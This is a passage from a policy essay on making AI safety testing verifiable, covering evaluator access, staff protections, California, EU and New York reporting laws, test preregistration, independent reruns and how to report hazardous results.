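Evaluators need employees to tell them which records to request, as Japan's nuclear regulator needed the tip about Hamaoka. OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders. An access agreement should therefore specify what staff may tell evaluators and protect staff who share it.

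Government institutes have the same problem where access is voluntary. Britain's AISI has no legal power to demand access to models, and it has reportedly lost access to some. Companies can withdraw voluntary access at any time, so a regulator that depends on testing these models needs a legal right to access them.

### What the law requires

Laws on AI safety reporting divide the evidence between the public and the government:

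| Law | Public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer's safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments | Summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage the risk | The full framework and model report, for the EU's AI Office |
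| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer's safety framework | Reports of serious incidents to the state |

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Omitting a bad result could count as misleading, but California would first have to learn of the missing test.

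The EU's Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Signatories commit to testing thoroughly and to giving the AI Office more detail than the public sees, which is sensible when the information is dangerous. But neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to register every safety test in advance, so even an official who reads the full report cannot be sure it is complete.

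California's and New York's laws rely mainly on the developer's own account. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. The value of those audits will depend on whether auditors can examine the developer's logs and choose their own samples, or can only review documents the developer has prepared.

### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Most AI models need no approval before release, so a register of AI tests would need another way to pressure developers to report, or it would have missing results like the American trial registry. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of government purchasing. A health ministry could similarly refuse to buy a model whose test results are overdue, just as medical journals refused to publish unregistered trials.

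AI tests are also far cheaper and more frequent than drug trials. A developer may test a model every few hours during training, and a public entry for each run would make the important ones hard to find. The developer would only need to register the tests it will use to justify a release or a risk rating, and log the rest automatically. Each entry should include the number of similar tests run before it. Otherwise the developer could privately try different setups until one gave a low score.

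Independent repetition is a more practical check for AI safety tests than for drug trials. Nobody can repeat the Vioxx trials on the same patients, but an outside reviewer with the right version of a model can rerun many tests in days at low cost. The developer has to keep the tested version and give the reviewer access to it without safeguards.

A safety report that stays valid for years, as a drug's might, would not work for an AI model, because a developer can change the model every week, while a drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. The developer could rerun a short set of tests after each update and repeat the full set after a large change or a serious incident.

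AI tests are often less direct than drug trials. Researchers in a heart trial can count deaths, but a developer cannot let someone build a weapon to see whether its model helps, so it asks the model laboratory questions. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Preregistration and full reporting would show readers what the developer measured, but not whether a low score means the model is safe.

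Some AI results are dangerous to publish, which is rarely true of a drug's side effects. A list of the questions that a model answered well could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, which then confirms in the public report that it has received them. A developer that withholds the questions should still report the test, and can almost always publish the date, the model version, the number of runs and whether the result crossed the threshold. If the exact score is sensitive, the developer can publish a range and give the exact figure to the institute.
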